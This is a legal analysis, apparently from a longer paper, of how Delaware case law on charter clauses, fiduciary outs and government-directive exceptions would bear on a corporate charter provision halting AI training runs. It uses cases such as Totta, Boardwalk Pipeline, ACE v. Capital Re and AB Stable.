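After *Totta*, a board that wrongly resumed training could not defeat a claim of disloyalty by citing a clause that makes its decisions "conclusive." It is less clear whether the ruling helps a stockholder who claims only that the exception did not apply. Lawyers have described the holding differently. *Fiduciary Duties* (2023), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, interprets it to mean that such a clause cannot change the standard of review for fiduciary claims. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, describes it more narrowly, saying that the clause could not prevent review for loyalty.

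The two opinions support different readings. McCormick reasoned that fiduciary duties come from equity, the judge-made law that the Court of Chancery administers. As the law firm McCarter & English explains, she held that a charter cannot displace those duties unless the corporation statute specifically authorizes it. Her reasoning would cover a training decision as well as an election. Seitz relied mainly on the statutory ban on excusing disloyalty, so a board that carelessly misjudged a safety exception could argue that his reasoning does not apply to it.

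Delaware judges also review elections closely because directors who control the vote count can keep themselves in office. A decision to train a model is operational, and no comparable rule puts it under enhanced scrutiny. Even without the "conclusive" clause, a court might apply only the business judgment rule at the second test, and the stockholder might lose there. The stockholder would then need to win at the first test by showing that the board had broken the charter.

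At the first test, where a clause places the board's judgment could decide the case. CCSB's charter applied the cap to "a group acting in concert", which is a question of fact, and a separate clause made the board's finding final. Once the courts set that clause aside, McCormick could decide for herself whether a group had acted in concert. If the cap had applied to "any group that the Board determines in good faith to be acting in concert", the condition would have been the board's belief. A court would then have had less to decide under the charter, though it could still have reviewed the directors' loyalty.

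The same difference could arise in a training-halt clause. "Except a run necessary to correct a dangerous defect, and the Board's determination shall be conclusive" resembles the wording that failed in *Totta*, while "except a run that the Board determines in good faith to be necessary" does not. Delaware's statute allows a charter term to depend on a determination by the corporation, and nothing in *Totta* forbids that. So the second clause may give the board more protection, even though it looks milder. This is an inference from the reasoning in *Totta*, because no court had to decide the point there.

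*Totta* should help a stockholder who wants to stop a training run and is not seeking damages. The plaintiffs sued only the company, to establish who had won the board seats, but Seitz still applied a section of the statute about directors' liability. A board therefore could not easily argue that the case matters only when someone seeks damages from the directors.

### Partnerships, and boards that rely on an expert's opinion

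Cases such as *DV Realty* show how Delaware judges read particular words, but they involve limited partnerships. The partnership statute allows an agreement to restrict or eliminate fiduciary duties, as long as it keeps the implied covenant. If a corporation copied a partnership's wording into its charter, its directors would still owe a duty of loyalty.

The long dispute over Boardwalk Pipeline Partners shows how far a partnership can protect a decision-maker. Loews Corporation sold part of its gas pipeline business to the public through Boardwalk in 2005, partly because the federal energy regulator had a favourable tax policy. In case the policy changed, the partnership agreement gave Boardwalk's general partner, which Loews controlled, a right to buy out the public investors. Before using that right, the general partner needed a lawyer's opinion, "acceptable to the General Partner", that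 Boardwalk's tax status was reasonably likely to have a "material adverse effect" on the maximum rates its pipelines could charge.

In March 2018 the regulator proposed to change the policy. Boardwalk's own staff expected little effect on its rates. Loews asked Michael Rosenwasser of the law firm Baker Botts, who had drafted the buyout clause in 2005, whether he could give the opinion, and he gave it in June. A second firm, Skadden, advised that it would be reasonable to accept the opinion, but did not decide whether it was right. The general partner bought out the investors for about $1.5 billion in July. Within a day of the closing, the regulator settled the policy, with no ascertainable effect on Boardwalk's rates.

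The Court of Chancery found that Baker Botts had not given its opinion in good faith, and awarded the investors almost $700 million. The Supreme Court reversed in *Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP v. Bandera Master Fund LP* (Seitz, 2022), relying on a clause that conclusively presumed good faith when the general partner acted on professional advice. The people who made the decision had reasonably relied on Skadden's advice, so the general partner owed no damages.

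That ruling left open whether the buyout had broken the agreement. Three years later, Justice Traynor (2025), writing for a 3–2 majority in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, held that it had. The agreement required an honest opinion from a lawyer applying independent expertise to the facts, and a second opinion about acceptability could not make up for a first one given in bad faith. The general partner still owed no damages. The court ordered a new decision on the investors' claim that Loews had wrongfully interfered with the agreement. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court's order in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2026) also revived a claim that the buyout had unjustly enriched Loews.

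A training halt might contain a similar exception for a run that an outside evaluator, acceptable to the board, considers reasonably likely to reduce risk. Requiring an outsider's judgment instead of the board's may be less strict than it looks, because the company would probably choose and pay the evaluator. On Traynor's reasoning, a court should ask whether the evaluator honestly applied its own expertise, and a challenger would probably look for evidence like that in *Boardwalk*.

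Baker Botts had assumed that the pipelines would charge every customer the maximum rate, although it knew that most paid less. It treated a proposed policy as final. It left out of its opinion an unsettled tax question that Loews's own analysts had called a potential "a-bomb outcome", and it did not wait for the regulator's next meeting, less than three weeks away. An evaluator under pressure could similarly assume that every safeguard will work, or sign before a difficult test is complete.

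LeGrow (2025), dissenting in the same case, thought the trial judge had replaced the lawyers' interpretation of the buyout clause with his own and then treated their disagreement as a sign of bad faith. The record was "far from perfect" for the defendants, but she would have found that the opinion met the condition. Two of the five justices would have upheld Baker Botts's opinion even though the evidence against the firm was unusually strong, so a challenger with weaker evidence could easily lose.

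A corporate charter probably could not copy the clause that protected Boardwalk's general partner. A conclusive presumption of good faith would face the same objection as CCSB's clause if directors used it to excuse disloyalty. Delaware's corporation statute already protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care, but a challenger can still try to prove that the directors lacked good faith or chose the experts carelessly.

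A court victory might also come too late to help. The investors in *Boardwalk* established the breach more than seven years after the buyout. A training run can finish in months, so a stockholder would need a court order while the run was still under way, probably before seeing most of the kind of internal messages that mattered so much in that case.

### Terms that let the board lift a halt without using an exception

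A board may not need the exception if another clause gives it the same power. The clearest example is a power to waive the halt. The wording "unless waived by the Board" requires no triggering event and sets no end date. Anyone challenging a waiver would have to prove a breach of fiduciary duty.

Leaving out a power to waive does not entirely solve the problem, as CCSB's earlier history shows. In 2015 Johnson asked the board to waive the voting cap so that he, his wife and one of his companies could acquire up to 24.99% of the stock. The board replied that it could determine whether the cap applied to a particular stockholder but had no authority to "simply waive" it. Before the 2021 election, the board had never applied the cap, and at least once a stockholder had voted shares above the limit. Usera explained that the extra votes had not changed the result. A board under a training halt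 could likewise respect the ban on waivers but conclude, for each training run, that the halt did not apply.

A power to define terms can give the board the same control less visibly. If a Covered Training Run is one "above the computing threshold set by the Board from time to time", the directors can set the threshold just above their next planned run. The company has then complied with its charter, and a stockholder would have to argue that the directors set the threshold in bad faith. A general power to "construe and apply" the halt is less dangerous after *Totta*, because CCSB's board had that power and McCormick still interpreted the key term herself.

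CCSB's charter did not define "acting in concert." On appeal, the company argued that the term should have its meaning in federal banking rules, which cover some parallel action without any agreement. Seitz rejected the argument because the company had raised it too late and the charter never mentioned those rules. A drafter who wants "training run" to have a regulator's meaning should therefore cite the regulation.

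The power to declare Release is broader than most exceptions because it ends the halt for every model at once. Drafters may try to limit it by requiring an evaluator's report "acceptable to the Corporation", but that wording doesn't specify who must accept the report. The same gap caused part of the *Boardwalk* litigation. The agreement required an opinion acceptable to the general partner, but either a board on which half the directors were independent or a Loews subsidiary run by Loews insiders could have acted for the general partner. The Court of Chancery chose the board, but the Supreme Court chose the subsidiary. Under a training halt, the choice might be between a safety committee and the chief executive, so the charter should name one of them.

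Qualifiers such as "material" leave room for judgment without specifying who exercises it. In principle the court decides whether an effect is material, as it decides any other fact, but someone inside the company has to apply the word first. The lawyers in *Boardwalk* disagreed on the threshold. A partner at Richards, Layton & Finger said he would have a "hard time saying" that a permanent 12% reduction was not material. Skadden's lawyers thought 11% was probably too little. Baker Botts chose anything over 10%, which was low enough to cover the 11.68% fall projected for one pipeline. Baker Botts was also unsure what "reasonably likely" meant, and Rosenwasser decided to treat it as more likely than not.

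The effect of the word "material" depends on where it appears in the clause. If the Trigger Event is a "material" increase in a model's ability to help build a weapon, the board can say that the increase was too small to start the halt. If the exception covers a halt that would have a "material adverse effect" on the company, the board will argue that the effect is large, which it usually will be for a company that sells AI models. A numerical threshold would remove much of this argument, although someone would still have to measure the result honestly.

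"Reasonable efforts" weakens the halt itself. If the clause reads "the Corporation shall not begin a Covered Training Run", a stockholder has to prove only that a run began. With "shall use reasonable efforts not to begin", the company can admit that it trained and argue that it tried not to. It might point to a search for alternatives, a delay of several weeks or the cost of breaking a supply contract. Efforts wording makes sense for results that a company cannot fully control, such as obtaining a regulator's approval. A company normally controls whether it starts its own training run, so the qualifier mostly gives it a defence.

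## Exceptions for the directors' fiduciary duties

A lawyer reviewing a draft training halt for a company's board would probably also ask for a fiduciary out, an exception that releases the company from the halt if obeying it would breach the directors' fiduciary duties. Nobody wants a charter that makes directors break the law, but depending on the out's wording and how a court interprets it, it could have no effect, or it could let the board resume training whenever it had a good business reason.

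### Why merger agreements contain fiduciary outs

Fiduciary outs come from merger agreements. After two companies sign, they have to wait for a stockholder vote and often for regulators, and a better offer may arrive in the meantime. As Sautter explains in *Rethinking Contractual Limits on Fiduciary Duties* (2010), the directors' duties to the stockholders can then conflict with the company's promise to complete the deal. A fiduciary out lets the company take a step the agreement forbids, or skip one it requires, when its directors would otherwise breach their duties.

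Both parties to a merger have a reason to write a fiduciary out into the agreement. The selling company cannot rely on a judge to supply one. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *The Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding Corporation, et al* (2017), Vice Chancellor Laster noted that directors may not abandon a binding merger agreement just because a better offer has come along. The buyer worries that a court will refuse to enforce an agreement that restricts the directors too tightly.

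The buyer's worry comes largely from the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Paramount Communications Inc. v. QVC Network Inc.* (1994). Paramount had agreed to merge with Viacom, and a clause in the agreement kept Paramount's directors from discussing a competing bid with QVC. The court held that a contract term is invalid to the extent that it limits directors in carrying out their duties. Paramount's directors "could not contract away their fiduciary obligations", so Viacom never gained any rights under the clause.

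In *Omnicare, Inc. v. NCS Healthcare, Inc.* (2003), the same court struck down a merger arrangement because it had no effective fiduciary out. NCS, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, had defaulted on about $350 million of debt. Genesis Health Ventures, which had lost an earlier bidding war to Omnicare, offered to buy NCS. According to one NCS director, Genesis wanted a "pretty much bulletproof deal". NCS's board promised to put the merger to a vote even if the board stopped recommending it, and two stockholders who together held over 65% of the votes promised to vote in favour.

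Omnicare then offered cash worth more than twice as much as the Genesis shares. NCS's board urged the stockholders to reject Genesis, but the two large holders had already committed enough votes to approve the merger. The court held these terms unenforceable because they forced the merger on the other stockholders and ruled out any alternative.

### What "required" meant in ACE v. Capital Re

Parties to a merger agreement can disagree about when its exception for the directors' fiduciary duties applies. In *ACE Limited v. Capital Re Corporation*, Vice Chancellor Strine (1999) had to decide what it meant for those duties to have "required" the directors to talk to a rival bidder.

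Capital Re was a specialty reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. In June 1999 it agreed to merge with ACE, which already owned 12.3% of its stock. Capital Re's stockholders would receive 0.6 of an ACE share, then worth a little over $17, for each of their own. The holders of another 33.5% had promised ACE their votes unless Capital Re's board validly ended the agreement. With nearly 46% of the votes, ACE was almost certain to win the stockholder vote, so in practice only the board could stop the merger.

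A no-talk clause forbade Capital Re to negotiate with another bidder or give it information. The clause had an out for unsolicited offers, with four conditions:

- The board had to conclude in good faith, on its financial advisers' advice, that the offer was reasonably likely to lead to a superior one.
- It had to conclude in good faith, "based on the written advice" of outside lawyers, that talking was "required" to prevent a breach of its duties.
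- The bidder had to sign a confidentiality agreement.
- The directors had to tell ACE what they were doing.

If the talks produced a better offer, another section let the board end the merger agreement. The board had to give ACE five business days to match the offer, and it had to pay ACE a $25 million fee.

ACE's share price then fell. By October 6, the day before the stockholder vote, the merger was worth less than $10 a share to Capital Re's stockholders. That day XL Capital, another insurer, offered $12.50 in cash. Capital Re's board held an emergency meeting. Its outside lawyer, Michael Silver, advised in writing that talking to XL would be "consistent with" the directors' duties, but not that their duties required it. At the meeting he went further and said the board could properly conclude that talks were required if it thought the offer reasonably likely to lead to a superior one.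 The directors reached that conclusion and began talks. XL raised its bid to $13 and, after ACE matched that, to $14.

ACE sued, arguing that the board could not talk to XL without a written opinion that its duties required the talks. Silver's letter fell short of that. Directors can often choose between two courses that are both consistent with their duties, but if their duties require one, taking the other is a breach.

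Strine refused to restrain Capital Re. He thought the clause was better read as leaving the final judgment to the board. The directors had to base their conclusion on written legal advice, but they could still conclude that their duties required talks even if the lawyers equivocated. If ACE's reading was correct, he thought the clause was probably invalid, because the directors would have let their lawyers decide what the board's duties required just when the company most needed the board's judgment.

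ACE also argued that the out could never apply. It said that *QVC* requires directors to seek the highest price only when they sell control of the company, and that this merger was not a sale of control. Their duties therefore could not require them to consider a higher offer, and no lawyer could honestly advise otherwise. Strine objected that this would make the out meaningless, which courts try to avoid when interpreting contracts. He also thought ACE had misread *QVC*, because directors who are not selling control still owe duties of care and loyalty.

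The ruling is weak authority. Strine heard argument and decided on the same day, called his reading tentative, and accepted that the wording could also support ACE's reading. The day after the ruling, ACE matched XL's $14 offer, and ACE and Capital Re apparently signed a revised agreement.

Even so, copying ACE's clause into a training halt would be risky. Suppose the exception applied when the board concluded in good faith, based on outside counsel's written advice, that its duties required it to train. On Strine's reading, a letter describing training as "consistent with" those duties might be enough, as long as the board also had good economic reasons. A company could easily get such a letter, because most honest business decisions are consistent with directors' duties.

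### Whether a charter needs a fiduciary out

The boards in *QVC*, *Omnicare* and *ACE* had restricted themselves by contract. In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a restriction that stockholders wanted to impose.

The pension plan of AFSCME, a public employees' union, owned stock in CA and proposed a bylaw requiring the company to reimburse the reasonable campaign expenses of stockholders who contested fewer than half the board seats and won at least one. CA wanted to leave the proposal out of its annual meeting materials. The two sides sent the Securities and Exchange Commission conflicting opinions on Delaware law, so the commission referred the question to the Delaware Supreme Court.

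The court held that stockholders could propose such a bylaw, but that this one would be unlawful as written because it left the directors no power to refuse payment when their duties required them to refuse. That could happen if, for example, a competitor's allies won a few seats in order to pass the company's secrets to the competitor. It did not matter that the stockholders, rather than the directors, would be imposing the restriction, though the court added in a footnote that this distinction would be decisive if the restriction were in the charter. It closed by saying that the bylaw's supporters could try to amend the charter or ask the legislature to change the law.

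AFSCME argued that the bylaw took the reimbursement decision away from the board, so the directors had no duty to breach. The court called this argument "more semantical than substantive". It should work better for a charter, because section 141(a) lets a charter, but not a bylaw, take a decision away from the board.

The court also discussed *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro*, a 1998 case in which a board had adopted a takeover defence that newly elected directors could not remove for six months. The *Quickturn* court struck down the defence, noting that the company's charter did not limit the board's authority.

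A training halt in a charter therefore probably does not need a fiduciary out to be valid, although the same halt in a bylaw probably would. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive, because *CA v. AFSCME* did not involve a charter amendment, and a charter cannot limit directors' powers in ways contrary to Delaware law. A challenger might cite *Totta* as an example of a charter clause that went too far. But CCSB's clause would have protected disloyal directors from the consequences of their actions, whereas a halt only removes one of the board's choices.

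Even without an out, directors can argue that a court should interpret a vague restriction to leave them free to do their duty. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Energy Partners, Ltd. v. Stone Energy Corporation* (2006), Energy Partners had promised Stone not to do anything that it could reasonably expect to "materially impair" their merger. Another company, ATS, then made a hostile bid for Energy Partners, on condition that Energy Partners' stockholders voted the merger down. Energy Partners and ATS argued that the promise did not forbid talks between them and that it would be invalid if it did. Vice Chancellor Parsons acknowledged that a literal reading might cover many of the steps in exploring the bid, but he held that the promise did not cover such talks. He therefore did not have to decide whether it was valid.

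A charter clause that forbids "any action that would materially increase catastrophic risk" could be treated similarly. The specimen clause is safer because it forbids a specific act.

### Directors' duties when a charter obligation falls due

Directors still owe fiduciary duties while their company is under a charter obligation. The *ODN* case shows what those duties can cover.

In 2008 funds managed by Oak Hill Capital Partners invested $150 million in ODN, the parent of an internet marketing business. ODN's charter let Oak Hill demand redemption of its preferred stock starting in February 2013. If the company lacked the money, a 2009 amendment required it to take "all reasonable actions" to raise more, as determined by the board "in good faith and consistent with its fiduciary duties".

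Oak Hill gained voting control in 2009. From 2011 the company stopped making acquisitions, prepared to sell two of its four lines of business, and saved its cash. It paid Oak Hill $45 million in 2013. The next year it sold its main source of revenue and paid another $40 million. Annual revenue fell from $141 million in 2011 to $11 million in 2015. Frederick Hsu, a founder of the business, sued the directors and Oak Hill.

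The defendants replied that the charter required the redemptions, so the directors had no decision to make and fiduciary duties did not apply. Laster agreed that directors do not have "Houdini-like powers to escape from valid contracts", but he refused to dismiss the claim because the directors still had to choose the company's best course "in a world where the contract is binding". Hsu lost on the central issue at trial. According to the law firm Shearman & Sterling, Laster found in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *The Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. Oak Hill Capital Partners III, L.P.* (2020) that the efforts to build up cash for the redemptions had been entirely fair.

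One passage in the 2017 opinion could help a board that wanted to ignore a halt. Laster wrote that a company may break a contract and pay damages if that is worth more to it than performing, which is known as efficient breach. In theory, stockholders could even sue directors for keeping a contract when breaking it would have been better for the company, though the business judgment rule would usually defeat the claim. Kramer Levin's *Hsu v. ODN Holding Corp. and the Rights of Unpreferred Stockholders* says the opinion suggests that directors' duties may sometimes require them to violate preferred stockholders' rights on purpose. A board could argue that a charter is also a kind of contract, and that training would be worth more than the cost of the breach.

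Efficient breach is probably a poor argument for breaking a halt. *Hsu* did not rely on it, so the passage discussing it is dicta. The argument also assumes that the company can compensate whoever loses from the breach, but a halt may protect people all over the world who own no stock, and nobody could calculate what the company owed them. As in *Totta*, a court would also test the training run against the charter before it considered the directors' duties, and a forbidden run should fail that first test.

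The opinion raises a more serious problem for the period before a halt begins. Laster held that directors' duties also govern decisions that affect whether a conditional obligation takes effect. In his example, a company chooses between two plans, and the one with higher returns would also make its debts fall due early. The directors should choose whichever plan leaves the stockholders better off after the company has paid its debts.

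Directors could think about a halt in the same way. If the Trigger Event is an outside evaluator's report, they might decide that stockholders would be better off if the evaluator started late or tested only a weaker version of the model. They could arrange this without breaking the halt, perhaps sincerely believing it was their duty. The charter can prevent this by specifying which model the evaluator must test and when.

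### The circularity problem

Suppose the blank in the specimen clause reads "except to the extent that compliance would breach the directors' fiduciary duties." An evaluator reports a dangerous capability, and the halt begins. The directors then conclude that a long halt would seriously harm the stockholders. Does the exception let them resume training?

A stockholder who wanted to enforce the halt would argue that the fiduciary exception never applies. Fiduciary duties govern how directors use the powers they have, and the charter has taken away the power to train, so obeying the charter cannot breach those duties. A footnote in *CA v. AFSCME* supports this reading, as does the rule that directors cannot use their duties to escape a valid contract. The purpose of the halt also supports it. Whoever adopted the halt knew that stopping would cost money, so the cost alone should not release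 the company.

The directors would reply that the exception must have a purpose. ACE's argument that the out could never apply was similarly circular, and Strine disfavoured it because it left the out meaningless. To give the exception some effect, a court could ask whether the directors would breach their duties by choosing not to train if the charter did not require a halt. The *ODN* charter also helps the directors, because it included the words "consistent with its fiduciary duties" in a mandatory term, and Laster treated them as a real limit on what the company had to do to raise money.

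Both precedents provide weaker support than they appear to. Strine also rejected ACE's reading because the clause would probably have been invalid without an effective fiduciary out. That reason does not apply here if a charter halt is valid without one. In *ODN*, the charter let the board choose among loans, share issues and asset sales, and the directors' fiduciary duties guided that choice. The specimen clause gives the board no choice about whether to stop.

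A court might also read the exception narrowly, so that the directors' duties govern only details the halt clause does not settle, such as whether engineers may take a few extra hours to shut a run down without losing their work. The exception would then have some effect, but the board could not use it to restart training.

A court would probably interpret this exception in a way that keeps the halt in force, adopting either the stockholder's reading or the middle one. But the directors' reading is plausible enough that a law firm could endorse it in a letter, and the company could then finish a training run before a court ruled. A drafter who accepts the stockholder's reading should delete the exception, because it adds nothing under that reading. If the drafter wants the directors' reading, the exception should apply where halting "would breach the directors' duties if this Article did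 not exist".

### How strict the wording is

Even on the directors' reading, a strictly worded exception would rarely apply, because the business judgment rule would nearly always protect a board that stopped training after an alarming report, even without a halt clause in its charter. Looser wording makes the exception much easier to use.

The table assumes that a court has adopted the directors' reading and decides for itself whether the exception applies. The halt has lasted six months. The company has lost a third of its customers but will survive. Its lawyers think that a court would have upheld a decision either to halt or to train if the board had been free to choose.

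| Training is allowed if... | What the company has to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| it is "required to avoid a breach" of the directors' duties | That continuing to halt would be a breach | No training, because halting is also lawful |
| the halt is "inconsistent with" those duties | That the halt conflicts with them | Probably no training, though the directors have an argument |
| the halt "could reasonably be expected to be inconsistent with" those duties | A realistic possibility of a conflict | Training, if the lawyers can describe a plausible claim |
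| training is "consistent with" those duties | That the duties permit training | Training |

Strictly, "inconsistent with" should mean the same as "required to avoid a breach", since directors who act inconsistently with a duty have breached it. But lawyers can more easily sign off on "inconsistent with". A lawyer might hesitate to write that halting would be a breach, but be willing to write that a long halt was inconsistent with the directors' duty to seek long-term value.

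"Could reasonably be expected to be inconsistent with" is a much weaker test because "could" requires only a possibility. Laster wrote that stockholders might in theory sue directors who kept a contract when breaking it would have been worth more. He expected such claims to fail, but a lawyer could still cite the remark as evidence that a conflict was possible.

The outcome also depends on who decides, since a court would review a board's good-faith determination much more lightly. The clause in ACE used the strict word "required" but let the board conclude in good faith that the standard was met, so Capital Re's directors could probably rely on it even with a letter that said only "consistent with".

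A charter could bar the board from resuming training without a lawyer's opinion. Strine distrusted that arrangement in a merger agreement, but a charter can give the board's authority to others. The charter would still need to guard against an opinion like the one in *Boardwalk*.

Merger agreements also attach consequences to using a fiduciary out. Capital Re had to pay ACE $25 million and give it a chance to match the rival bid. A training halt has no counterparty to collect a fee, so the company faces no consequence for using the exception unless the charter imposes one.

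Some merger agreements tie the fiduciary out to a specific event instead of the directors' duties in general. Sautter describes three versions of the out that lets a board stop recommending a merger. The broadest applies whenever the directors would otherwise breach their duties, and the narrowest applies only when a superior offer arrives. The intermediate version also applies after an "Intervening Event", often defined as something the board did not know about and could not reasonably have foreseen when it signed. In a training halt, that definition would exclude complaints such as lost revenue and a rival's progress, because anyone who adopted a halt could have foreseen them.

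In a public benefit corporation, "fiduciary duties" would include the duty to balance stockholders' returns against wider interests. The directors could nearly always defend a halt as a reasonable balance, so their duties would almost never require them to train. But looser wording would let them argue, as an ordinary board could not, that the halt was inconsistent with the public benefit itself, perhaps because a less careful company would take the lead. They could make that argument during almost any halt if the charter's stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's benefit.

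### The case for keeping an out

The best reason to keep an exception for the directors' fiduciary duties is that a halt could bankrupt the company without making anyone safer. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model can help build a biological weapon, and the halt begins. A month later the evaluator discovers that it mixed up two sets of test results and that the model is harmless, but it goes out of business before it can withdraw the report. The charter allows Release only with that evaluator's approval, and the company has enough cash for four months. If the company obeys the charter, its staff will lose their jobs, its stockholders will lose their money, and a less careful company may buy its models out of bankruptcy.

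A promise can quickly become a bad one. The value of Capital Re's merger fell by more than 40% in four months, and a fiduciary out let its directors respond. Without a lawful way to end a pointless halt, directors may evade it dishonestly, for example by calling the next training run "maintenance". Doing so when training is harmless might make it easier to do again when training is dangerous.

Amending the charter would solve the problem if there were time. The board could recommend an amendment, and stockholders facing the loss of their investment would probably approve it. At Anthropic, the founders control a majority of the general vote and could speed this up considerably, unless the charter also required other approvals. A fiduciary out would matter only if the company ran out of money before the vote or if the stockholders refused. If they refused, the out would let the directors overrule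 the stockholders, whose consent the law requires for a charter amendment.

The fiduciary out also fits the problem poorly. The example is persuasive because the model is harmless, but an ordinary corporation's fiduciary duties mainly concern the company's value to its stockholders. Directors could make nearly the same argument if the company were four months from bankruptcy and the model could help someone build a weapon. An exception that applied when an independent body found the evaluator's report wrong would save the company in the first case without releasing it from the halt in the second.

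## Exceptions for legal requirements and government directives

Lawyers will also want an exception for training that the law requires, since no charter can authorize a company to break the law. Suppose that during a halt, a court orders a developer to retrain a model that reveals patients' medical records. The company has to obey the order despite its charter. Directors who knowingly have a company break the law breach their duty of loyalty, so a charter clause could not protect them if they ignored the order.

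A narrow exception for training "required by law" adds little. It avoids a dispute over whether the charter or a court order takes precedence, and it lets the drafter limit any training run to what the order requires. Conflicts between the halt clause and the law should be rare. Regulators mostly care about what a model does to people, and a company can usually satisfy them by withdrawing the model, in which case the law does not require it to train.

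Contract law already excuses some promises that a government order makes impracticable to keep. Section 264 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that many courts follow, states the rule. According to the official commentary, the party seeking the excuse must have tried in good faith, where appropriate, to avoid the order. A bare exception for training "required by law" omits that condition, so a company could use it without objecting to the order.

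A broad exception can permit almost anything, because "consistent with government guidance" covers any run that the guidance does not advise against.

### The scale from law to policy

Governments can tell a company what they want in several ways, which differ mainly in whether the company may refuse. The table lists these from strongest to weakest and assumes that the exception covers training that the instruction "calls for".

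| Instruction | Example | May the company refuse? | Training the exception permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or court order | A judgment ordering the company to retrain the model that reveals medical records | No | The run the judgment orders |
| Binding agency order | A regulator's final order to retrain a model by a set date | No, unless a court suspends or overturns it | The run the agency orders |
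| Directive | A cabinet secretary's letter telling the company to improve its model | Only if no law backs the letter | Disputed, unless the charter defines "directive" |
| Guidance | A published recommendation to retrain models that give unsafe medical advice | Yes | Any run that follows the recommendation |
| Request | An official asks for a model that is better at chemistry | Yes | Whatever an official is willing to ask for |
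| Policy | A national strategy that calls for American leadership in AI | Yes | Nearly any run |

Checks on government directives weaken most between binding orders and guidance. The government needs legal authority to issue a binding order, and the company can challenge it in court. To issue guidance, an official needs only a reason to write a letter, and a company that wants to train has no reason to object.

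"Directive" has no settled legal meaning. Presidents issue directives to their own agencies, regulators issue them to banks, and journalists use the word for almost any firm instruction. A court would probably interpret the word partly by those around it. In "a statute, order or other binding directive", it covers only instructions with legal force, but in "a directive, guidance or request" it could include an instruction given by phone.

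### Orders and advice during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments issued orders and advice within days of each other, so courts had to distinguish between the two. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered insurance policies that paid out when a business could not use its premises because of "restrictions imposed" by a public authority. The lower court had held that only measures with the force of law counted.

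The Supreme Court thought that was too narrow. An instruction could count if its terms and context showed that people had to comply, even if the authority had not yet used any legal power. The prime minister's instruction on 20 March 2020 that pubs, gyms and other named businesses close that night could count, although the closure regulations came into force only the next day. Four days earlier he had said that people should avoid pubs and theatres, which is closer to advice.

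A Delaware court could read an undefined "directive" the same way. If the Commerce Secretary wrote that a developer "must resume training by Monday", the company could argue that the letter was a directive even if no statute supported it. The comparison is distant, since an English court was reading insurance policies as an ordinary policyholder would. But a drafter can avoid the argument by writing "legally binding directive".

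An order may also cover only part of what a company wants to do. In *In re Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020), a restaurant's lease excused it from its obligations for as long as government orders hindered it. The governor of Illinois had banned on-site dining but still allowed takeaway. The restaurant could have used its kitchen, about a quarter of the floor space, so the bankruptcy court held that it owed a quarter of the rent. An order to correct one model should likewise excuse only the training needed to correct it, and this is much easier to establish if the charter says "to the extent".

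Some promises have no exception for emergencies. In September 2019 AB Stable, a subsidiary of a Chinese insurance group, agreed to sell a company that owned 15 luxury American hotels for $5.8 billion. The buyer was MAPS, part of the South Korean investment group Mirae Asset. Until the sale closed, the seller had to run the business in the ordinary course, "consistent with past practice". When the pandemic arrived, the hotel company closed two hotels, sharply reduced services at the others, and laid off or furloughed thousands of staff.

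The seller argued that these were ordinary responses to an extraordinary event. In *AB Stable VIII LLC v. MAPS Hotels and Resorts One LLC* (2020), Vice Chancellor Laster rejected that argument and ruled that MAPS could refuse to complete the purchase. The seller had promised to run the business as it had in the past, so it did not matter that other hotel companies were responding in much the same way.

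Another clause in the agreement, on events that would seriously damage the hotels' value, did have an exception for calamities. Laster held that this exception covered the pandemic, but he did not apply it to the promise about running the business. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in December 2021. The seller could have asked MAPS for consent, which MAPS could not unreasonably withhold, but it made the changes before asking.

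Suppose a new pandemic begins during a training halt, and health officials say that a better model would speed up vaccine research. If the charter has no exception for this, *AB Stable* suggests that training would breach it, even if the run seemed sensible. The company would have to seek Release or a charter amendment before training. An emergency exception elsewhere in the charter, such as in the definition of Trigger Event, would probably not help.

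A stockholder might still have trouble stopping the training run. MAPS only wanted to get out of a purchase and did not ask Laster to order a hotel reopened. A judge asked to block vaccine research would weigh the harm on both sides and might refuse, even after finding a breach. Some drafters will think the risk to the public from a halt is still too high and write an exception for declared emergencies. They should then require a binding order for a specific run, because an emergency declaration can last for years.

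### Martin Marietta v. Vulcan: a legal requirement the company created

A company's own actions can also trigger a legal requirement to do what its agreement forbids. Delaware's courts ruled on such a case in 2012, in a dispute between the two largest American producers of aggregates (crushed stone and similar materials used in construction).

In the spring of 2010, the chief executives of Martin Marietta and Vulcan began to discuss a friendly merger. Ward Nye of Martin Marietta was especially anxious about secrecy, because another company had recently attempted a hostile takeover of his company after talks about a joint venture failed. Martin Marietta and Vulcan signed two confidentiality agreements. The main one forbade either company to reveal the talks "other than as legally required".

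A separate paragraph covered outside demands, such as subpoenas and requests for documents in legal proceedings. A company that received one had to notify the other company, give it a chance to comment, and then disclose only what the law required.

After the friendly talks failed, Martin Marietta made a hostile offer in December 2011 of half a share of its own stock for each Vulcan share, and nominated four candidates for Vulcan's board. Federal securities rules require a company making such an exchange offer to describe its merger talks with the target over the previous two years. Martin Marietta published a history of the talks, along with confidential information from Vulcan, and argued that the law required the disclosure.

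Martin Marietta also argued that the notice procedure applied only to outside demands, so it could decide for itself what to publish under securities rules that its own offer had triggered. On this reading, a legal requirement the company had triggered itself would have faced fewer checks than a subpoena. Martin Marietta said it had disclosed only what its lawyers advised was necessary, but it blocked all inquiry into how it had made that decision.

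Strine (2012), then head of the Court of Chancery, ruled for Vulcan in *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Company*. He held that the agreement allowed disclosure only in response to an external demand and after the notice procedure. Martin Marietta had also repeated the information to investors and journalists, which no law required, and had used Vulcan's information to plan the hostile offer, although the agreements allowed its use only for a negotiated deal.

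Strine barred Martin Marietta from pursuing its offer and its board candidates for four months, roughly as long as the agreements would have kept it from using the information. He thought such extensive breaches might have justified a longer ban. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the injunction in July 2012. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Co* (2012), Martin Marietta complained that the ban would effectively delay it by a year, because it would miss the deadline for nominating directors. The court replied that the company's own conduct had caused the delay.

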